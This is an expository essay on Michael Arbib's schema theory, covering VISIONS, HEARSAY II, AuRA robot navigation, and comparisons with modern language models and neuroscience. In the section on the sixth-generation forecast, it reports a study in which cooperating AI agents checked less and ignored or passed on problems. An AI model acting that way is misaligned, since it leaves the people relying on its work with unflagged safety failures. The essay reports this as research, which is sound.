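Arbib's main example of a working system is VISIONS, a picture-interpreting program developed at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Draper, Collins and colleagues (1989), in *The Schema System*, explain that the program's low-level routines first extract "tokens", descriptions of parts of the image. Other routines then group the tokens into larger structures that might correspond to objects. Draper, Brolio and Collins (1988), in *Image Interpretation by Distributed Cooperative Processes*, call each schema an "expert" on one type of object. A schema instance represents the hypothesis that such an object is at a particular place in the scene. Instances that fit together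 strengthen one another, while those that conflict with the emerging interpretation lose activity.

In most of Arbib's examples, schema instances exchange simple signals, much like the numbers in the table. Barnden points out that VISIONS is an exception, because its instances set up goals and hypotheses that are visible to the whole system. This makes VISIONS similar to HEARSAY II, a speech-understanding system from Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, which kept its hypotheses about sounds, syllables, words and phrases in a shared store called a blackboard. Separate programs, each with one kind of knowledge, read the blackboard and added or revised hypotheses. For example, a program for words might add both "ice cream" and "I scream" for the same sounds, and a program for grammar could then favour "ice cream" if the previous word was "some".

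However, HEARSAY II also had a scheduler that chose which program to run next. It is therefore better evidence that a system can combine many partial sources of knowledge than that a system can work without a central controller. Arbib himself claims only that a schema network does not "in general" need a top-level executor.

The evidence from VISIONS is limited too. Draper, Brolio and Collins ran their experiments on nine images and presented results for three. VISIONS missed the mailbox and the white patch even though it had already found the house. The house instance could presumably have supported the hypothesis that the patch was a wall, as the trunk supports the foliage, but cooperation and competition can only select among hypotheses that some schema has proposed.

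### Too many interpretations

Proposing more hypotheses creates its own problem. Barnden objects that a region that could be foliage or ice cream could equally be cotton, a cloud, car exhaust, mashed potato, a hairdo or a smudge on a window. A realistic system would have to handle very many instances quickly, and he wants to see it shown that existing methods can do this. Arbib had essentially raised the same problem himself when discussing VISIONS.

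A winner-take-all network solves part of the problem. If a hundred interpretations of one region all inhibit one another directly, they form 4,950 rival pairs. With a shared inhibitory unit, they need only a hundred connections to it and a hundred back. Support can't be pooled like this, because it depends on which interpretations are paired. Foliage should support a trunk, for example, but not a cone. Two neighbouring regions with a hundred interpretations each have 10,000 possible pairings, and the system has to encode which of them are compatible.

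The regions themselves are also uncertain. Draper and colleagues say that an image yields thousands of tokens, which the system could group in a "combinatorially explosive" number of ways. 1,000 tokens can form about 166 million groups of three. VISIONS therefore has to use knowledge about objects to decide which groups to consider, before it has finished recognising the objects.

Barnden suggests that Arbib should have considered working from the whole to the parts. A scene's simple features, taken together, might first suggest a schema for the entire scene, such as a park, which would then suggest trees. This would reduce the number of competing schemas, but a wrong first guess could exclude the right answer, and Barnden doesn't claim that this approach has better prospects than Arbib's. Artificial neural networks now routinely classify pictures into thousands of categories, so the number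 of categories alone is no longer a convincing objection, although most of these networks don't interpret each part of a scene through interactions among schema instances.

### Several instances of one schema

The lack of a neural account of multiple instances is harder to work around. Barnden explains the difficulty by supposing that one network of neurons implements a schema. The firing rates of those neurons can represent the details of a single instance, but if there are two instances, the same neurons would have to fire at two different rates at once.

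Simply superimposing the two patterns risks mixing them up. In Barnden's example, a system that represents both "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sally" must not end up in the same state as one that represents "John loves Sally" and "Bill loves Mary".

Another option is to have several copies of the network. These could be permanent, as in the frog's winner-take-all network, which can have a separate unit for each direction in which a fly might appear. That is practical for something as simple as a fly detector, but with 1,000 kinds of object and 10,000 positions, a copy of every object schema at every position would mean ten million copies. The brain might instead recruit neurons to form copies when it needs them, but then a theory has to explain how it does this fast enough, how other circuits use such unpredictable groups of neurons, and how the groups disband afterwards.

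Barnden's remaining option is to use small networks that store only an instance's parameter values and how far its process has got. This is close to Arbib's 1993 suggestion that instances may be only stored parameter settings. The toad model he developed with Alberto Cobas already works in a similar way. Its single turning circuit receives one set of parameters for turning towards prey and another for turning away from a predator.

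If each schema used only one set of values at a time, some cooperative computation would remain possible. Foliage and ice cream could compete, because they belong to different schemas. But two hypotheses about where the same trunk is would be instances of one schema, so they couldn't compete directly. In 1987 Barnden thought cooperative computation would be important even without multiple instances, but he regarded multiple instances as the main substance of Arbib's general theory of schemas.

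## What brain research and machine building should take from each other

An engineer who wants several instances of a schema has an easier job than a brain theorist, because a computer can copy a program. The two fields also judge success differently. Arbib wrote in 2003 that a robot has to perform well at a reasonable cost, whereas a brain model has to fit new experimental results. His example is Valentino Braitenberg's early model of the cerebellum, which was influential but wrong, partly because nobody yet knew that the output cells of the cerebellar cortex inhibit other neurons. A robot controller based on the same model might still have worked well.

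### What brain research gains

Neuroscientists have names for the brain's structures, such as regions, neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons). Arbib and colleagues think schemas add a vocabulary for functions, which brain theorists can share with roboticists and students of animal behaviour. Researchers can use this vocabulary to describe what a process does before anyone knows where in the brain it happens.

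Schemas can also make large models more manageable. In his 2025 article, Arbib suggests that a model could map one part of the brain in detail and treat the others as schemas, which summarise the "contracts" between parts. For example, a detailed model of how the motor cortex controls a grasp could include vision only as a schema that supplies the object's size and position. But the contract may be wrong. If real visual areas supply the size later than the model assumes, the detailed part may get the timing of the grasp wrong.

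Computer models also make theories precise enough to test. Barnden mentions that the 1989 book outlines H. M. Gigley's "lesionable" model of sentence comprehension. Researchers can disable part of such a model and compare its mistakes with those of people with brain damage.

Researchers can use robots to test whether a proposed mechanism would work in a physical body. The team that found that landing bees keep the ground's image moving at a constant rate also tried this rule on a robotic gantry. A test like this can show that the rule is enough for a smooth landing, but not that bees use it.

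### What machine building gains

A bee flying down a tunnel stays in the middle by keeping the images of the two walls moving across its eyes at equal rates. The image of a nearer wall moves faster, so equal rates mean equal distances. Arbib and colleagues report that engineers used the same strategy in a robot that follows corridors. The robot doesn't need a map or a measurement of its distance from either wall.

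Arbib wanted engineers to borrow the brain's larger organisation too, with many processes running at once, perception that serves action, and specialised parts. Ronald Arkin did much of this in AuRA, the Autonomous Robot Architecture. *Motor Schema — Based Mobile Robot Navigation* (Arkin, 1989) adapts a version of Arbib and House's frog model in which prey attracts the animal and barriers repel it. In AuRA, a goal replaces the prey and obstacles replace the barriers. Each active motor schema produces a velocity (a speed and a direction), and the robot adds these velocities together.

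An obstacle's schema pushes the robot directly away from the obstacle at this speed:

G × (S − d) / (S − R)

Here d is the robot's distance from the centre of the obstacle, R is the obstacle's radius, S is the distance at which the push begins, and G sets the push's strength. If R is 1, S is 5, G is 2 and d is 3, the push is 2 × (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1. Suppose the goal pulls the robot north at speed 1. If the obstacle is due west, it pushes the robot east, and the robot goes north-east. If the obstacle is due north, the push and the pull cancel and the robot stops.

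Arkin added a "noise" schema that makes small random movements, which can free the robot from a dead spot. Schemas can also communicate. When something blocks a pavement, the schema for staying on the path weakens its pull so the robot can go round. In a corridor the pull stays at full strength, because leaving the path would mean hitting a wall.

AuRA's perception is closely tied to action. If a mailbox stands in the robot's way, one schema instance may use it as a landmark while another treats it only as something to avoid, without having to identify it as a mailbox. In simulations, Arkin also made the robot account for uncertainty. Once its confidence that an obstacle was there exceeded 50%, the distance at which it began steering away grew with that confidence.

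Arkin tested the schemas on a mobile robot called HARV, which travelled along corridors, steered around obstacles outdoors and followed moving objects. It moved at only about 10 centimetres per second, and each ultrasonic scan took two or three seconds to process, so it swayed from side to side in narrow spaces. The experiments are good evidence that schemas are a practical way to organise a robot's behaviour, but they don't show how much parallel hardware would help, because the schemas ran one after another on an ordinary computer.

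Control in AuRA is also only partly distributed. Arkin and MacKenzie's *Planning to Behave* describes three levels of planning above the schemas. A mission planner handles the overall task, a navigator chooses a route, and a pilot selects schemas for each part of it. The selected schemas then run concurrently without consulting a map. If they fail to reach the goal, for example because the robot is stuck in a dead end, the planner looks for another route. So Arkin got reliable behaviour by combining local interactions with planning that used more than local information.

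Schemas also gave engineers a way to write robot programs. Lyons and Arbib (1989), in *A formal model of computation for sensory-based robotics*, note that most earlier robot languages were ordinary programming languages with some robot commands added. They based their own language, RS, on the characteristics of robot tasks. They defined it using port automata, abstract machines that exchange messages through connection points called ports. A schema that finds a bottle could send the bottle's position through a port to a schema that moves the arm. The formal definitions make it easier to check a plan before a robot carries it out, and to generate plans automatically.

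Arbib says that other researchers developed similar ideas about robots independently, and that the best-known route into robotics may have been Rodney Brooks's "subsumption architecture", which builds a robot's behaviour in layers. Arkin's work, by contrast, drew directly on schema theory.

### The sixth-generation forecast

At the end of the 1989 book, Arbib described what he called sixth-generation computers. According to Barnden, Arbib expected them to be collections of cooperating agents, closely embedded in their surroundings, which would blur the distinction between computers and robots. They would be able to learn and to communicate with users through graphics, and would perhaps contain neural networks. Programmers would specify tasks for small agents, which would then learn to do them.

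Arbib was right about learning, but he probably underestimated neural networks. They are now much more than components, since one large network does most of the computation in a typical language model. He was also partly right about programming, since people now routinely give an AI system a task by describing it in ordinary language. But Arbib expected each agent to learn its job after receiving the specification, whereas a language model is already trained and can often do a new job without any change to its connections.

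*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of cooperating AI models. Each model can do many kinds of work alone, whereas a schema for detecting barriers does only one job. On software and consulting tasks, the teams could act less safely than a single agent, largely because their members checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Having the agents criticise one another did not reliably help, but naming a safety lead did. This suggests that cooperation between capable agents doesn't automatically produce good control, though the study did not test cooperative computation in brains.

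The forecast about robots has come true more slowly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, has published a research preview of a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot.

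That arrangement resembles the high-level schema and interpreter in Arbib's account of writing with a paintbrush on a pole. It supports his advice to give machines specialised parts, at least for current robots.

### Learning in machines and people

Barnden reports that Arbib was "somewhat sceptical" that the neural network learning methods of 1989 could explain human learning as a whole. Arbib thought they dealt poorly with declarative memory, the memory for facts and events that a person can state. He also expected that different domains would need their own learning techniques.

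One of those methods was back-propagation, which compares a network's output with the desired output and works backwards through the layers to adjust the connections. Engineers have since used it to train networks that can answer questions about almost any subject. The same basic method works for text, images and computer code, so machines have needed far less domain-specific learning than Arbib's view might suggest.

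But his doubt was about people, so the success of these machines does not settle it. In 2025 he still called back-propagation "non-biological". He points out that the brain has several kinds of learning and memory. The hippocampus, for example, helps store episodes from a person's life, while dopamine in the basal ganglia helps the brain learn from rewards. A person can remember a conversation after hearing it once, whereas a language model's connections normally stay fixed while people use it. Engineers can train the model further, but it may then lose some of what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

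Arbib's view of how children learn language has fared better. Barnden says Arbib rejected innate word classes and an innate universal grammar. The book describes a model by J. C. Hill in which a two-year-old puts words into the same class when people use them in similar ways. The child still starts with some innate schemas, including ones for this kind of classification.

Language models also learn grammar from how people use words, without a programmer giving them a list of nouns and verbs. This shows that a system can learn grammar without an innate set of word classes. It is weaker evidence about children, because the models train on far more words than any child hears.

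### Prediction and understanding

In his 2025 article, Arbib responds to a workshop on AI and neuroscience that the US National Institutes of Health held in November 2024. Most of the talks he discusses were about using machine learning to find patterns in large datasets. He accepts that this can produce good predictions but wants models that also explain how the brain works. For instance, a network trained on recordings from a frog's brain might predict which fly the frog will snap at without showing that the competing neurons inhibit one another.

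Doris Tsao's research on face recognition in macaques impressed him most. She found that certain groups of neurons represent a face by its position on 50 scales, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance. Her finding comes closer to an explanation because it identifies what the neurons' activity represents.

Arbib also proposes reviving the Brain Operation Database, which he worked on with colleagues. It let researchers compare models by their parts and connections, the principles they used and the experimental findings they matched. They could then try to combine models that explained different findings. Arbib says the project failed because it lacked tools that AI can now provide. A new version could complement Brain-Score, which ranks models by how closely they match large sets of brain and behavioural data.

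### How much of the brain to copy

Some speakers at the workshop wanted to imitate the brain in more detail, including the branches through which neurons receive inputs and astrocytes, the cells that support neurons. Detail can be useful. Arbib cites a fruit fly brain model with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections that accurately reproduced the activity of taste neurons and of a small circuit for grooming the antennae. But he also notes that researchers can use a few simple rules to explain how ants form bridges with their bodies, without modelling any neurons.

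Arbib therefore thinks the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. Schemas may be enough for planning occupational therapy, while treating a psychiatric disorder may require genetic analysis. Extra detail can hinder engineers. In their survey of robot designs, Arbib and colleagues found that the most convincing robot controllers inspired by the cerebellum were "only remotely based" on its structure. Researchers had usually applied the more detailed models only to robots that could move in two independent ways.

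Convolutional networks, which are used for image recognition, were inspired by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex. They apply the same small filter at every position in an image, although real visual neurons vary much more. This unrealistic simplification makes the networks easier to train, because using one filter with 9 adjustable numbers at 10,000 positions requires learning only those 9 numbers, while separate filters would require learning 90,000.

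Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) see a greater need for neuroscience. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, they call it an "essential driver" of progress in AI. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must behave just like a real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They expect that matching animals' perception and movement will be most of the work towards general AI, and that the step from there to human-level intelligence will be much smaller.

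So far, AI has developed in a different order. Language models are extremely capable at mathematics and programming but still control a robot's joints poorly. This is evidence against the idea that engineers must master animal skills first, but they can still use animals as a guide to building better robots, which is closer to Arbib's own advice.

Zador and colleagues also point to the brain's efficiency, saying that a human brain uses about 20 watts, while training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. That much energy could run a brain for about 5,700 years. Arbib argues that a fair comparison should consider energy use per person, since one AI system may serve many millions of people. Divided among 100 million users, GPT-3's training energy would be about 10 watt-hours each, enough to run a brain for half an hour. Answering the users' questions would take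 more energy.

Another objection is that nobody yet knows which details are safe to leave out. *A Schema-Based Robot Controller Complying With the Constraints of Biological Systems* argues that it is premature to ignore the brain's functional architecture when researchers know so little about its mechanisms. This is a serious problem for a theory of the brain, but less of one for an engineer, who can leave something out, see whether the robot still works, and put it back if it doesn't.

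### Do language models remember a plan?

At the workshop, Evelina Fedorenko proposed using language models as a "model organism" for studying human language, much as biologists use mice. She said the models' internal representations resemble those in the human brain when both process the same text. Arbib has two main objections. He thinks she overlooks what animals can teach us about the evolution of language, and he doubts that language models produce sentences the way people do.

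A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Arbib says that from one word to the next, the model keeps the prompt and the text written so far, but no internal working memory of its overall plan. He concedes that someone might claim the model recomputes the plan each time.

His description leaves out an important feature of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. As a transformer processes each token, its layers produce sets of numbers called keys and values. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier positions and the values to get information from them. The software normally stores these numbers in a "key-value cache". The cache contains results of the model's earlier computation as well as information about the words themselves, so a plan formed at one token can influence many later ones. If the software deleted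 the cache, it could calculate essentially the same numbers again from the text, so whether the model stores a plan or recomputes it is mostly a matter of efficiency.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) also provides direct evidence of planning, from a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The plan was therefore present before the model began the line, and it helped determine the words that followed.

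This contradicts Arbib's statement if he means that no information about a plan carries over between words. But the cache works differently from human working memory. The model adds new entries without revising old ones, and what a late layer computes at one token cannot reach the early layers at the next, except through the text the model writes. So Arbib may still be right that language models are a poor guide to the timing of language processing in the brain. Researchers can measure that timing with event-related potentials, voltage changes on the scalp after a person hears or reads a word. A good model of the brain would need to explain these changes as well as produce the right sentence.

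### Safety and human-machine symbiosis

Some neuroscientists want engineers to build emotion into AI systems from the start, since emotion helps animals adapt. Arbib replies that emotion may be irrelevant to some systems and harmful in others, a concern he raised in a 2005 chapter called "Beware the passionate robot". He does think a tutoring program might be easier to use if it simulated certain emotions, which wouldn't require it to have them.

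Arbib also doubts that the brain is a good model of safety. In response to a call for explainable and trustworthy AI, he writes that "Humans are neither explainable nor trustworthy." Patrick Mineault, a speaker at the workshop, had described the human brain as the only safe general intelligence at present. Arbib answers that history and current events are full of unsafe human intelligence. If so, making an AI system more like a brain would not by itself make it safe. Explainable AI is still worth pursuing, because engineers can choose how to design a machine and may be able to make it easier to understand than a person.

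More broadly, Arbib is concerned with human-machine symbiosis, in which people and machines work closely together and come to depend on each other. He asks whether AI will enrich people's lives or turn more of them into "cogs in AI-dominated workplaces or social outcasts". He wants society to help eight billion people find meaning in their lives instead of becoming "increasingly disposable". He thinks this will require changing capitalism and other social systems to benefit everyone, not just a privileged few, but leaves the details outside the article's scope.

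Arbib traces this concern to two 1972 publications, an essay in *The American Scholar* and the first *Metaphorical Brain*, and credits the neurophysiologist Curt Bell with much of the influence. In 1976 he published a paper with both "cooperative computation" and "man-machine symbiosis" in its title. His 2025 discussion of symbiosis is mainly about dignity, work and purpose, and does not cover machines escaping human control.
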